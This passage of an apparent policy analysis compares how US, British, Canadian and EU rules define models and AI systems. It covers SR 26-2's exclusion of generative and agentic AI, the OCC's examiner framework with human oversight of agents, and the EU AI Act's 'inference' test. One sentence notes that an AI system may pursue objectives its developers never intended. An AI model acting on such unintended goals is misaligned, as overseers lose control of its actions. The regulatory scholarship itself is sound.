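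Under the footnote, banks should still manage the tools it excludes, using their own "risk management and governance practices" to guide the controls on any tool outside the guidance. The 2011 footnote on qualitative approaches called for a "rigorous control process", which was vague but did set a level of rigor. Under the new footnote, the bank's own policies are the standard, so a bank with weak policies has little to measure itself against.

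### Fewer banks and lighter duties

The agencies also narrowed the guidance by bank size. They expect it to be "most relevant" to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, and generally exclude smaller banks because they consider those banks' ordinary risk management enough. A smaller bank may still need the guidance if its models are numerous and complex or if it does business outside traditional community banking. A $10 billion bank that lends mainly through automated models could therefore be covered or excluded.

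For banks that use the guidance, the amount of work a model requires depends on its materiality, which has two parts. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio involved. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and the agencies generally consider models riskier if they are used to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk. Either part can make a model material. A model that predicts defaults on a $40 billion mortgage portfolio would be material because of its exposure, while one that covers only a small portfolio could be material because the bank relies on it to meet a regulatory requirement.

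If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it may only have to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. Even for material models, the agencies dropped the yearly review and let the timing of validation vary with the model's purpose, method and rate of change. They describe the model inventory as "common industry practice". They also accept that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, if it informs the relevant people of the model's limitations and adds controls such as limits on use.

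The guidance is not enforceable by itself. The agencies write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. They can also act against unsafe practices involving a chatbot, so a credit-default model inside the guidance and a chatbot outside it are in similar legal positions. The definition probably matters more inside the bank, where staff use it to decide what goes into the inventory and what the validators examine. A validator who wants to delay a product also has a stronger case if the supervisors' guidance covers that product.

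The lighter duties for immaterial models weaken the case for narrowing the definition, because they would have made a broad definition easier to comply with. A bank could have listed an email assistant as an immaterial model and only monitored whether it was put to more serious uses. By excluding generative AI altogether, the agencies saved banks that work but also removed the monitoring from the guidance.

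### The agencies' reason and the replies

The agencies' only stated reason for excluding generative and agentic AI models was that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC (2026) presented the whole revision as part of its effort to reduce "unnecessary burden" on banks. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that carried the guidance, also announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information (a formal call for public comment) "in the near future" on model risk, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

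There is a reasonable argument for excluding generative AI. The previous guidance lasted fifteen years, and its validation methods suited models that stay the same between redevelopments. If the agencies had written detailed methods for language models in April 2026, those methods might have been out of date within a year, while examiners continued to apply them. Asking for comment first would let the agencies learn about banks' current practices before issuing guidance on them.

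The agencies have been slow to issue the request. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists no such request between late April and June 2. CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents*, an undated post online by late August, reports that the agencies had published no timeline. It is unclear whether they issued the request later in the year.

Critics object less to the reason for the exclusion than to the gap it leaves. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that bankers will have to sort out many concerns about AI by themselves, especially those about agents. It cites a finding by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Hardly anyone used such products in 2021, however, and the figure covers the whole economy. It is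 evidence that generative AI creates legal risk in general, but it provides little evidence about banks' models.

CIMCON, which sells risk-management software, advises banks to apply the principles behind SR 26-2 to generative and agentic AI now. It recommends an inventory, monitoring, independent review, documentation and human accountability, adapted to the ways these systems fail. This advice is close to what the footnote already calls for, but more specific. CIMCON also reports that examiners are already asking questions that 72% of banks cannot answer, though it has a commercial interest in that figure.

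In May the OCC warned in a regular risk report that AI was "significantly transforming" the cyber threats to banks. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) took this as a sign that guidance on AI governance was coming. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* raises a related worry about AI agents that spend customers' money. It compares the situation to the one before the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the federal law that set basic protections and liability for electronic payments. The association considers it unsettled who is liable when an agent errs, pays the wrong recipient or falls for a scam. Guidance on models could not have answered that question, because it covers how banks check their tools and leaves liability to other law.

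State officials went further than the federal agencies. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, although the largest, such as JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, have national charters. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the state agencies' umbrella group had published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Most state-supervised banks have far less than $30 billion in assets, so the playbook reaches many banks for which SR 26-2 matters little. Eight days later, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that federal banking agencies had "spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance" and that the attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

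A milder reply is that examiners never needed the definition. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners have some tools to make sure banks' AI operates safely, even though the federal guidance stopped short of rules. His argument gained some support in the autumn, when Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three top American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI. According to their anonymous sources, the questions covered Chinese-developed technology, AI agents in cyber defence and whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems.

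If that account is right, the regulators excluded agentic AI from the guidance in April and were asking banks about it by October. Regulators can still supervise AI that the definition leaves out, but their supervision is harder to predict. Before 2026, banks complained that examiners applied the guidance to tools that did not meet its definition. Examiners can now ask about AI agents without any agreed text on what a good answer is, so banks may have a similar complaint again.

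### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC produced such a text on November 4, 2026, though only for its own examiners. *Super Intelligence* (2026), numbered Bulletin 2026-54, introduced a framework for evaluating how banks use "super intelligence" (SI), the name federal agencies have had to use for AI since September. James Gallagher, the OCC's chief national bank examiner, signed both this bulletin and the April bulletin that excluded generative AI.

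The OCC defines SI broadly, as the technologies covered by section 9401(3) of title 15 together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Examiners cannot inspect a technology's promise, so in practice the statutory definition sets the limits. A footnote adds that SR 26-2's principles already apply to systems that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the framework is therefore "more applicable to generative and agentic SI". Together, SR 26-2 and the OCC's framework give OCC examiners a basis for examining most AI in a bank.

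In November the OCC again called these technologies novel and fast-changing, but it treated their novelty as a reason to write a "living document" and update it regularly, rather than to leave them out as it and the other agencies had done in April. This is the best reply to the agencies' original argument. Rapid change is a good reason to avoid fixed validation methods, but a weaker reason to say nothing about which uses are the most dangerous, because a payment sent to the wrong account does the same damage whichever version of a language model sent it.

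The framework has sixteen components, an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers, and a lexicon. Under this method, a bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" (how far the system acts in place of people) and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, including whether the bank can reverse an action, how much money and how many customers it affects, how sensitive the data are, and which systems the AI has permission to use.

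The framework distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. With a human "in the loop", a person approves each output or action before it takes effect. With a human "on the loop", the system acts on its own while a person monitors it and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The choice depends partly on volume, since nobody can read and approve ten thousand card payments an hour. Banks may also record in advance what an agent may do, who can start it, what data it can reach and when a person must suspend it. The OCC also suggests applying some principles of model risk management, and adapting how often and how independently systems are checked if they change often, give varying answers or depend on an outside supplier.

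The framework is optional for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with it and does not intend it to set enforceable standards. Examiners are not to treat SI as a separate category of risk. Morrison Foerster nevertheless advises that the document gives banks insight into what examiners may consider. Banks will probably prepare for the questions, since they can read them beforehand. Because only the OCC issued the framework, it does not cover the examiners of state-chartered banks.

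### A simple agent that can move money

The OCC notes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. SR 26-2's definition would not cover the agent, which shows how a test based on complexity can miss a risky tool.

Suppose a bank has a hypothetical agent that pays a supplier's invoice without human approval if the invoice matches a purchase order and is for $50,000 or less. The agent meets no part of the definition of a model, because it estimates nothing, is not complex, and follows a deterministic rule with no theory behind it. The footnote also excludes it if the bank regards it as agentic AI. The bank therefore has only its own policies to use in deciding which controls to apply.

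Suppose a programming error makes the agent pay every invoice twice. If it handles 200 invoices a day, averaging $20,000 each, the bank sends out an extra $4 million a day until somebody notices. Some suppliers will return the money, but others may be slow to repay or insolvent. An error by the drafting tool, by contrast, puts a false sentence into a memo, and a colleague has a chance to catch it before anyone acts on it.

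An OCC examiner following the framework would start from those consequences. The agent spends money, its mistakes are hard to reverse, and no one approves its payments, so it would probably rank well above the drafting tool. The examiner might ask about a daily spending limit, an alarm for duplicate payments and a way to switch the agent off. If the bank required a clerk to approve each payment, the agent could move down the ranking even though its code had not changed, provided the clerk had time to review 200 invoices a day.

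| System | SR 26-2 | OCC framework |
|---|---|---|
| Rules-based agent that pays invoices | Outside the definition | Probably high risk |
| Language model that drafts internal memos | Outside, as generative AI | Probably low risk |
| Machine-learning program that predicts defaults | Covered, with checks that depend on materiality | Mostly left to SR 26-2 |

SR 26-2 excludes both the agent and the drafting tool, while the framework distinguishes between them. But the framework imposes no requirements, so the bank could leave the agent without a spending limit until an examiner judged the practice unsafe or the duplicate payments began.

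The agent might even fall outside the framework's scope. The second sentence of section 9401(3) refers to systems that turn what they perceive into a model. A program that compares an invoice with a purchase order arguably builds no model, so a bank could say the agent is ordinary software. The OCC's choice of example suggests that it reads the statute more broadly. A bank that disagreed with the OCC's reading would still have to control the agent as an operational risk, as it does its other payment software, but neither document would then apply to the agent.

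## Britain and Canada: a broad bank definition that includes AI

The invoice-paying agent that falls outside the American definition would probably count as a model in Canada. British supervisors would expect a large bank to document its controls over the agent even if it did not count as a model. Both countries define a model more broadly than SR 11-7 did, and neither excludes generative and agentic AI as SR 26-2 does.

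### The British wording

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, issued *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. SS1/23 defines a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses theories, techniques and assumptions from statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to turn input data into output.

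The PRA took nearly all of this definition from the American guidance of 2011, but replaced "quantitative estimates" with "output", which can be quantitative or qualitative. A language model that sorts customers' complaints by subject is therefore a model in Britain, even though its output is words. A British bank that wants to exclude an email assistant needs a different argument from the one American banks used. The principles apply to models that inform business decisions, "regardless of technology", so the bank could argue that nobody bases a business decision on the emails. However, the PRA counts everyday operational decisions as business decisions.

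Taken literally, the definition would also cover a loan interest calculator, which uses mathematics to turn data into output. The PRA addresses this in its background text, which describes models as a subset of quantitative methods whose outputs are estimates, forecasts, predictions or projections, and so are inherently uncertain. That description excludes the calculator, but it fits a chatbot's meeting summary rather badly, so whether such tools count as models is less clear than the definition alone suggests.

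The PRA treats deterministic methods, such as fixed rules, separately. If such a method is not a model but is complex and materially affects business decisions, the bank should consider applying the relevant parts of its model risk framework. For the rest, the PRA generally expects "sound and clearly documented management controls". The invoice-paying agent is too simple for the first provision and would probably fall under the second.

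Although its definition is broad, SS1/23 covers only banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. A small lender that uses machine learning to approve every loan may not have this permission, in which case the PRA only invites it to consider the principles.

### The Canadian wording

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final text of *Guideline E-23* in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. The guideline defines a model as an application of "theoretical, empirical, judgmental assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI/ML methods" that processes input data to generate results. (ML is machine learning.) The definition omits the word "quantitative", and its "or" means that a model can rest on assumptions alone, without statistical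 techniques. The law firm Deeth Williams Wall notes that the previous version covered only models that generate quantitative estimates.

OSFI also defines AI in a footnote. The part quoted by Deeth Williams Wall (2026) includes "content" among an AI system's outputs, which the OECD's 2019 definition did not.

The Canadian definition is limited mainly by its description of a model's three components. The second, the processing component, "identifies relationships between inputs". A program that only adds up expenses arguably identifies none. The invoice-paying agent checks whether an invoice matches a purchase order, which is a relationship between two inputs, and its $50,000 limit is a judgmental assumption. If the agent is a model, its level of autonomy is one of the factors OSFI lists for rating its risk.

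E-23 also covers more institutions than SS1/23. OSFI's 2017 guideline was for deposit-taking institutions. The new one adds insurers and applies to every federally regulated financial institution, including foreign bank branches.

### What firms objected to

Firms in both countries told the supervisors that the definitions were too broad, but neither supervisor narrowed its wording. In Britain, several of the 26 respondents pointed out that including qualitative outputs went beyond SR 11-7. *PS6/23* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) reply to the consultation, explains that the PRA wanted to cover recommendation systems, such as a program that suggests further products to a customer, and other AI with qualitative output. The PRA added that other regulators, including Japan's, had made the same change. Deloitte's *From Principle to Practice* confirms that the PRA kept its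 proposed definition.

Several respondents also feared that the provision on deterministic methods would cover tools that banks do not normally call models. The PRA responded by giving examples, including electronic trading systems built from many interdependent components and systems for detecting financial crime and money laundering. American banks had spent years arguing with examiners about the crime-detection systems. British banks at least knew in advance which tools the PRA had in mind, although the phrase "consider whether" still leaves the decision to them.

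Canada's regulator, OSFI, was blunter in its replies to comments, which Munipalle summarised in a letter on *Guideline E-23*. When some complained that the definition was too broad, OSFI replied that it had left the wording "intentionally broad". Firms also asked whether they could exclude low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents and writing marketing emails with ChatGPT, from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI offered no exclusion. It told them to reflect the low risk in the rating they gave each use, and said that its principles "do not vary based on the algorithmic approach to modeling". This is close to the opposite of the American footnote, which sorts by technique.

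Both supervisors made concessions on other points. The PRA had proposed to cover all banks but limited SS1/23 to those with approved capital models, because it had not yet settled its regime for simpler firms. It also let banks choose which factors determine a model's complexity, after seven respondents called its approach to tiering too prescriptive. OSFI dropped pension plans from the guideline and confirmed that firms need to list only models that carry risk in the inventory. It had planned to give firms twelve months to prepare, but allowed nearly twenty after they asked for three years.

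OSFI conceded less on products bought from vendors, which supply much generative AI. Firms wanted a grace period to validate a vendor's update after it had gone live, and some said that vendors would not provide enough documentation. OSFI refused the grace period, but it allows firms to have an exceptions policy for limited uses before validation is complete. It left firms responsible for getting the documentation from vendors.

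### How tiering keeps a broad definition affordable

Under E-23, a bank surveys its business for anything that meets the definition, then decides whether each model carries more than negligible risk. If a model does, the bank adds it to the inventory with a provisional rating, based on quantitative factors such as the size of the portfolio and qualitative factors such as autonomy and the effect on customers. The rating determines how often and how thoroughly the bank reviews and monitors the model, how much it documents, and how senior the approver must be. If the model's use or data change materially, the bank rates it again.

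A bank can skip most of these requirements for a model with negligible risk. The bank keeps six pieces of information on each model it identifies, such as the model's owner, origin and rating. A model in the inventory needs eleven more, including its data sources, limitations and next review date.

To illustrate the time saved, suppose a bank finds 2,000 models and spends two hours identifying and rating each. It rates 1,700 as negligible, 250 as moderate and 50 as high. A review takes 40 hours for a moderate model and 200 for a high one.

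| Rating | Models | Hours to identify and rate | Hours to review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1,700 | 3,400 | 0 | 3,400 |
| Moderate | 250 | 500 | 10,000 | 10,500 |
| High | 50 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| All | 2,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 24,000 |

If the bank gave all 2,000 the 200-hour review, it would need 404,000 hours. With tiering, the harmless tools take up about a seventh of the work, which is roughly the work that the broad definition adds. In return, the bank has a record of each tool and a person responsible for it.

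Banks in Britain similarly rate each model for materiality (how much money or how many customers depend on it, and what it is used for) and for complexity, which can include how hard the model is to explain. The resulting tier determines how rigorously and how often the model is validated. The PRA expects smaller and simpler firms to need less elaborate criteria.

Tiering gives banks an incentive to understate a model's risk rather than claim that it is not a model. In the example, a bank saves 200 hours by rating a high-risk model as negligible. Both supervisors anticipated this. OSFI wants a robust process to approve and track exemptions, and the PRA wants validators to reassess each model's tier independently. But the reassessment takes place during validation, so a model in the lowest tier may wait a long time for it. British respondents asked the PRA to set a minimum frequency of validation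 for that tier, but the PRA declined because it thought a standard minimum would not suit every firm.

### Evidence from Britain

The PRA has since found signs of the problem. In October 2025, at two roundtables on AI with 21 firms, it presented findings from a review of how firms governed AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), the slides from these meetings, reports that some firms' inventories did not match their own policies. For example, a policy might give every AI model at least a medium complexity rating while the inventory listed AI models as low. The slides do not give the number of firms or a reason, so the mismatch could come from carelessness or from an attempt to save work. Either way, models that the definition covered were due for lighter checks than the bank's own rules required.

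The PRA also doubted some of the checks. It thought that monitoring every six months might not be often enough for AI models that keep adjusting to new data. It also warned that popular methods for explaining a model's predictions assume that the inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true of real data. A borrower's income and house price tend to rise together, for example, so such a method may credit one with the influence of the other, and a bank can misunderstand how an AI model works even after classifying it correctly and validating it on schedule.

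There is little information on costs. The consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) held a roundtable that month with heads of model risk from ten banks and building societies. Participants reported a "significant headcount increase" and materially higher costs from documenting and managing the extra models and deterministic methods, but the published summary gives no figures. They also welcomed the clarity of SS1/23 and the higher standing it gave their work. Despite the broad definition, they were still debating what counts as a model, including the incentives to "classify or de-classify" tools to manage the burden. They thought that simple aids such as grammar correction might not count.

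Firms that spoke to the Bank of England were more positive. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers three meetings in late 2025, at which several participants called SS1/23 pragmatic and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Speaking to their supervisor may have made them more polite, but several still criticised validation. They said the traditional approach, which tries to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, could not continue in its current form as generative and agentic systems spread. They suggested more testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems may do. The firms wanted to change the methods but did not ask the PRA to change the definition.

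Banks also need to decide what to validate. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of the Bank's advisory group on AI discussed how SS1/23 applies to AI models, prompts and retrieval layers (the software that finds documents for a language model to use). If a bank treats the prompt as part of the model, adding a sentence to the instructions could count as a model change and need testing. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that SS1/23 predates widespread generative AI and does not explicitly address all its risks.

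By late 2026 much of the AI in British finance was of this type. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on an official survey of 196 firms, in which generative AI made up 56% of reported AI systems. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models were 17% of use cases. The two surveys had different categories and respondents, so the growth is uncertain, but an exclusion like the American one would now leave out more than half of the AI systems the 196 firms reported.

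Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as making payments or executing trades. Although 94% had firm-wide policies, principles or standards on AI, only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. This suggests that firms find it easier to write a policy than to keep checking their systems. It does not show that banks were ignoring SS1/23, because the survey also included insurers and investment firms.

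The Bank holds that its approach should stay neutral between technologies but may need additions. In April 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, wrote that it intended to build on the 2023 principles that year. She added that its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, had asked for further work on agents in payments and markets. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. A bank that validates its own trading agent cannot see how other banks' agents will react to the same news, so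 even the broadest definition of a model would not deal with this risk by itself.

Canada has no comparable evidence because E-23 is not yet in force. OSFI reported only that many institutions had already begun work on the draft's reforms.

### What the three countries can show

| | US (SR 26-2) | Britain (SS1/23) | Canada (E-23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | April 2026 | May 2024 | May 2027 |
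| Main institutions | Banks above $30 billion in assets | Firms with approved capital models | All federally regulated financial institutions |
| Output | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative or qualitative | Any results |
| Fixed rules | Outside, if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them | Documented controls, and more if complex and material | Inside, if they meet the general definition |
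| Generative AI | Outside | Inside, if it informs business decisions | Inside |

The comparison shows that excluding generative AI was a choice. The British and Canadian supervisors faced the same fast-changing technology and similar complaints from industry, but kept generative AI in scope by varying the duties. The British experience is also evidence against the claim that a broad definition stops banks from using AI, since 86% of the firms in the 2026 survey used it. The survey cannot show whether they would have adopted more AI, or done so sooner, under a narrower definition.

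It also cannot show which definition prevents more harm. There seem to be no public counts of AI failures at banks that would allow a comparison, and the definitions have overlapped for too short a time. The banks also differ, and so do the consequences of not following the guidance. The American agencies have said that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2, while the PRA expects each firm to make a named senior manager accountable for its model risk framework. If British banks turned out to have fewer failures, that accountability might explain the difference as well as the definition would.

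The PRA intends its expectations to apply across a British group, including overseas subsidiaries, so a British bank's American subsidiary should manage a generative AI tool as a model even though SR 26-2 excludes such tools. Researchers could compare these subsidiaries with American banks of similar size and business to hold the market constant. But few British banks have large American subsidiaries, and researchers would need inventories and failure records that banks keep confidential.

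## The EU AI Act: from a list of techniques to "inference"

The EU AI Act covers companies and public bodies in every industry, so its definition of an "AI system" affects far more organisations than any bank supervisor's definition of a model. In 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a definition based on a list of techniques. By 2024 legislators had replaced the list with a more general test of whether a system "infers" how to produce its output. The Commission then issued guidelines that exclude several kinds of software, partly for reasons that are hard to reconcile with the Act.

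### The 2021 draft

The Commission's draft of April 2021 defined an AI system as software that is built with a technique listed in an annex and generates outputs such as predictions or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The annex had three groups of techniques: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems (programs that apply knowledge from human specialists); and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

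The mixed group made the definition very broad. Glauner (2022), in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission*, objected that the draft would class any software that computes a mean as AI, because computing a mean is a statistical procedure. Glauner, who teaches AI in Germany, had given evidence on the draft to German and French parliamentary committees in May 2021. He feared risks for every company that used software, and preferred rules for specific uses that did not mention AI. He was right about the wording, but coverage alone brought few duties, because the draft kept its heaviest requirements for high-risk uses. For example, software that averaged a shop's monthly sales would have counted as an AI system, but the shop would have had almost no duties under the draft.

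In her feedback on the draft, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt said the definition was deliberately broad "to offer broad protection", and that the draft then distinguished high-risk systems from the rest.

In *A serious loophole in Europe's draft AI Regulation?*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, pointed out that the draft's phrase "human-defined" also left out objectives that an AI system sets for itself. For example, the passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination, but the system may set further objectives as it drives, such as avoiding a collision. ICCL wanted the phrase removed, and the final Act omits it and refers to "explicit or implicit objectives". This matters for alignment risk because a system may have objectives that its developers never intended or wrote down.

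### Bryson's warning about second-best systems

By early 2022, some people were calling for the definition to be restricted to "complex" machine learning and to reasoning that people ordinarily regard as intelligent. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, responded that March in a *Wired* essay, *Europe Is in Danger of Using the Wrong Definition of AI*. According to the Hertie School's summary, she favoured a simple, broad definition and thought the restriction could leave AI without enough oversight. She also warned that the wrong definition "might push companies and governments to use the second-best system."

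The summary gives that warning about a definition that is too broad, but the incentive is easier to see with a narrow one. If the Act covered only complex machine learning, an employer could replace the neural network that ranks its job applicants with a cruder formula. The formula might make more mistakes, but the employer would no longer have to check for them. A broad definition would cover both tools, so switching would not avoid the checks. A very broad definition could still lead some firms to avoid software altogether, much as the American guidance made it cheaper for banks to rely on their staff's judgment than on a model.

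Bryson (2025), in *From Definition to Regulation*, calls the final Act a "rock-solid piece of legislation", though she is not a neutral judge because she had advised on it from its earliest stages.

### The Council, the Parliament and Article 3(1)

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position in December 2022. It limited the definition to systems built with machine learning or with logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which removed the statistical group that Glauner had criticised. The European Parliament's definition, adopted in June 2023, named no techniques and took most of its wording from the OECD.

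The final Act combines the two. Article 3(1) lists no techniques and closely follows the OECD's updated definition of November 2023. The Council's two groups of techniques remain in recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law and help courts interpret it.

The 2021 draft would also have let the Commission amend the list of techniques by itself, which would have kept the list current but allowed officials to change the scope of the whole Act. In *The Challenge of Defining AI in the EU AI Act*, Boone (2025) argues that the definition should be broad enough to cover future technology and should be changed only through the EU's legislative process. Article 3(1) formally meets the second condition, but the Commission keeps some influence because the Act requires it to publish guidelines on what the definition means.

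### The seven elements

The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide Article 3(1) into seven elements. The table gives the European Commission's reading of each element and an estimate of how much software that element excludes.

| Element | The Commission's reading | Software it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| "Machine-based" | Runs on hardware and software of any kind | None |
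| "Varying levels of autonomy" | Can produce an output that nobody controls by hand | Only fully manual tools |
| "May exhibit adaptiveness" | May go on learning in use, but need not | None |
| "Explicit or implicit objectives" | Has goals that developers coded, or that its behaviour reveals | Hardly any |
| "Infers" how to generate outputs | Uses machine learning, or logic- and knowledge-based methods | Fixed rules and simpler software |
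| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions and the like | Hardly any |
| Influence on an environment | Affects physical objects or digital spaces | Hardly any |

The Commission sets a very low bar for autonomy. A program that works out a recommendation by itself from figures a clerk types in is autonomous enough to qualify. Adaptiveness excludes nothing, because the Act says only that a system "may" exhibit it. That leaves inference, which the Commission calls an "indispensable condition" for distinguishing AI from other software.

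Engineers use "inference" to mean running a trained model. The EU's "capability to infer" also covers an earlier stage, in which a system derives a model or an algorithm from data. In the Commission's example, developers train a spam filter on emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam. The filter learns which features go with each label and uses those patterns to sort new emails. A filter that only applies a rule an employee wrote, such as blocking every email that contains the word "lottery", does not infer how to sort emails.

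Because the test includes the building stage, a system that stops learning at release can still be AI. The Act does not require a system to have learned from data, either. It can instead infer from knowledge that specialists have encoded, but such systems are much harder to distinguish from those that recital 12 excludes because they are based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". In its guidelines, the European Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI because they reason from encoded knowledge to a conclusion about a patient. It later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference.

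### The argument over logistic regression

The most important borderline case was logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome such as a missed loan payment. Analysts choose the inputs, such as income and existing debt, and the computer uses past cases to work out how much weight each should have. It then converts the weighted total into a probability. The method derives a model from data, which fits recital 12's description of inference, but statisticians used it long before anyone called it AI. Banks still use it in credit scorecards.

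In late 2024, before writing its guidelines, the Commission consulted the public and named logistic regression as a method that had raised questions. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, analysed the replies. Its *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025) reports that industry organisations, AI providers and AI deployers together made up 47.2% of respondents, and citizens 5.74%. Many respondents wanted regression and decision trees (which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions) excluded from the definition of AI.

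One of them, AFME, represents banks in Europe's financial markets. AFME (2024) argued that these methods are neither autonomous nor adaptive, always give the same output for the same input, and are easy for people to understand. Most of this does not affect whether a system meets the definition in Article 3(1). Adaptiveness is optional, and a large trained neural network can also give the same output for the same input. AFME proposed replacing "may" with "does" in "may exhibit adaptiveness", which would have exempted every system that stops learning before release, however powerful. Its point about understanding is better, because a validator can read the weights in a small regression and see why it rejected a borrower. That is a good reason for lighter checks, although the definition does not mention explainability.

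The marketing federation FEDMA drew a similar line in its *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation for Commission Guidelines* (2024), contrasting AI's "dynamic, learning-based, non-deterministic processes" with static systems that follow hard-coded rules. A trained regression fits neither description, because it learned from data but no longer changes.

CAIDP Europe, a civil society group, wanted a broader definition. Its proposal did not require inference and covered machine-based systems whose outputs "may mimic human behaviour" and can influence an environment, so it could have included many programs with fixed rules. CEPS also found that some respondents feared developers would present AI systems as traditional software to escape scrutiny.

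The Commission's guidelines exclude systems used "to improve mathematical optimisation" or to speed up and approximate established methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could mean that regression itself is outside the definition, or only that tools for speeding it up are. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* that the first version, released in February 2025, excluded systems based on logistic regression, as the financial sector and especially banks had requested.

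ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) gives the opposite reading of the same passage and argues that regression is excluded only when it helps with optimisation. It cites a later paragraph in which the Commission distinguishes improvements to a system's computing performance from adjustments to its "decision making models". On this reading, a regression used to decide who receives public assistance would fall in the second category, and so within the Act.

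ICCL's reading fits the Commission's examples better. One is a machine-learning model that speeds up weather simulations, and another allocates satellite bandwidth. Neither makes decisions about people. But the Commission then writes that "those models" can infer yet remain basic data processing, and "those models" could easily mean the regressions. A bank and a regulator can therefore cite the same guidelines for opposite conclusions about whether the definition covers the bank's scorecard. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

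### Testing the Commission's reasons

ICCL's strongest objection is that the Commission contradicts the Act's own text. Recital 12 states that an AI system's capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". The Commission accepts that its optimisation aids can infer but still classes them as basic data processing, and it is hard to see how both can be true. The Commission could have excluded these tools on the ground that they affect nobody's rights, but that would have been a judgment about risk, which the Act leaves to its risk tiers.

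The guidelines also treat long use as a sign that a method is basic. ICCL replies that a method's age "should be irrelevant". Age has some value as evidence, since people have had time to learn how an old method fails, and the Commission writes only that long use "could be" an indication. But the Commission applies the idea inconsistently, since it counts early medical expert systems as AI despite their age. The test would also exclude more systems from the definition every year without any change in their risk, because today's neural networks will eventually be old too.

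The exclusion of "basic data processing" is easier to defend. It covers databases that sort customers, ordinary spreadsheets, and dashboards that chart a company's sales without recommending a response. None of these learns, reasons or models at any stage. ICCL did not contest these examples, and excluding them addresses much of Glauner's complaint about software that computes a mean.

But the exclusion could also cover a formula like the one used to calculate British exam grades in 2020. A developer in an EU country could argue that such a formula falls outside the Act because people wrote all its rules, even though evaluating students is one of the Act's high-risk uses.

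The third exclusion covers "classical heuristics", or rules of thumb for finding a good answer when an exact one would take too long. The Commission's example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores each position with a formula, without having learned from past games. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. Looking ahead through moves is a search method, and the guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that make a system AI. A chess program poses little risk, but a company might use the same kind of search to decide which employees work at night.

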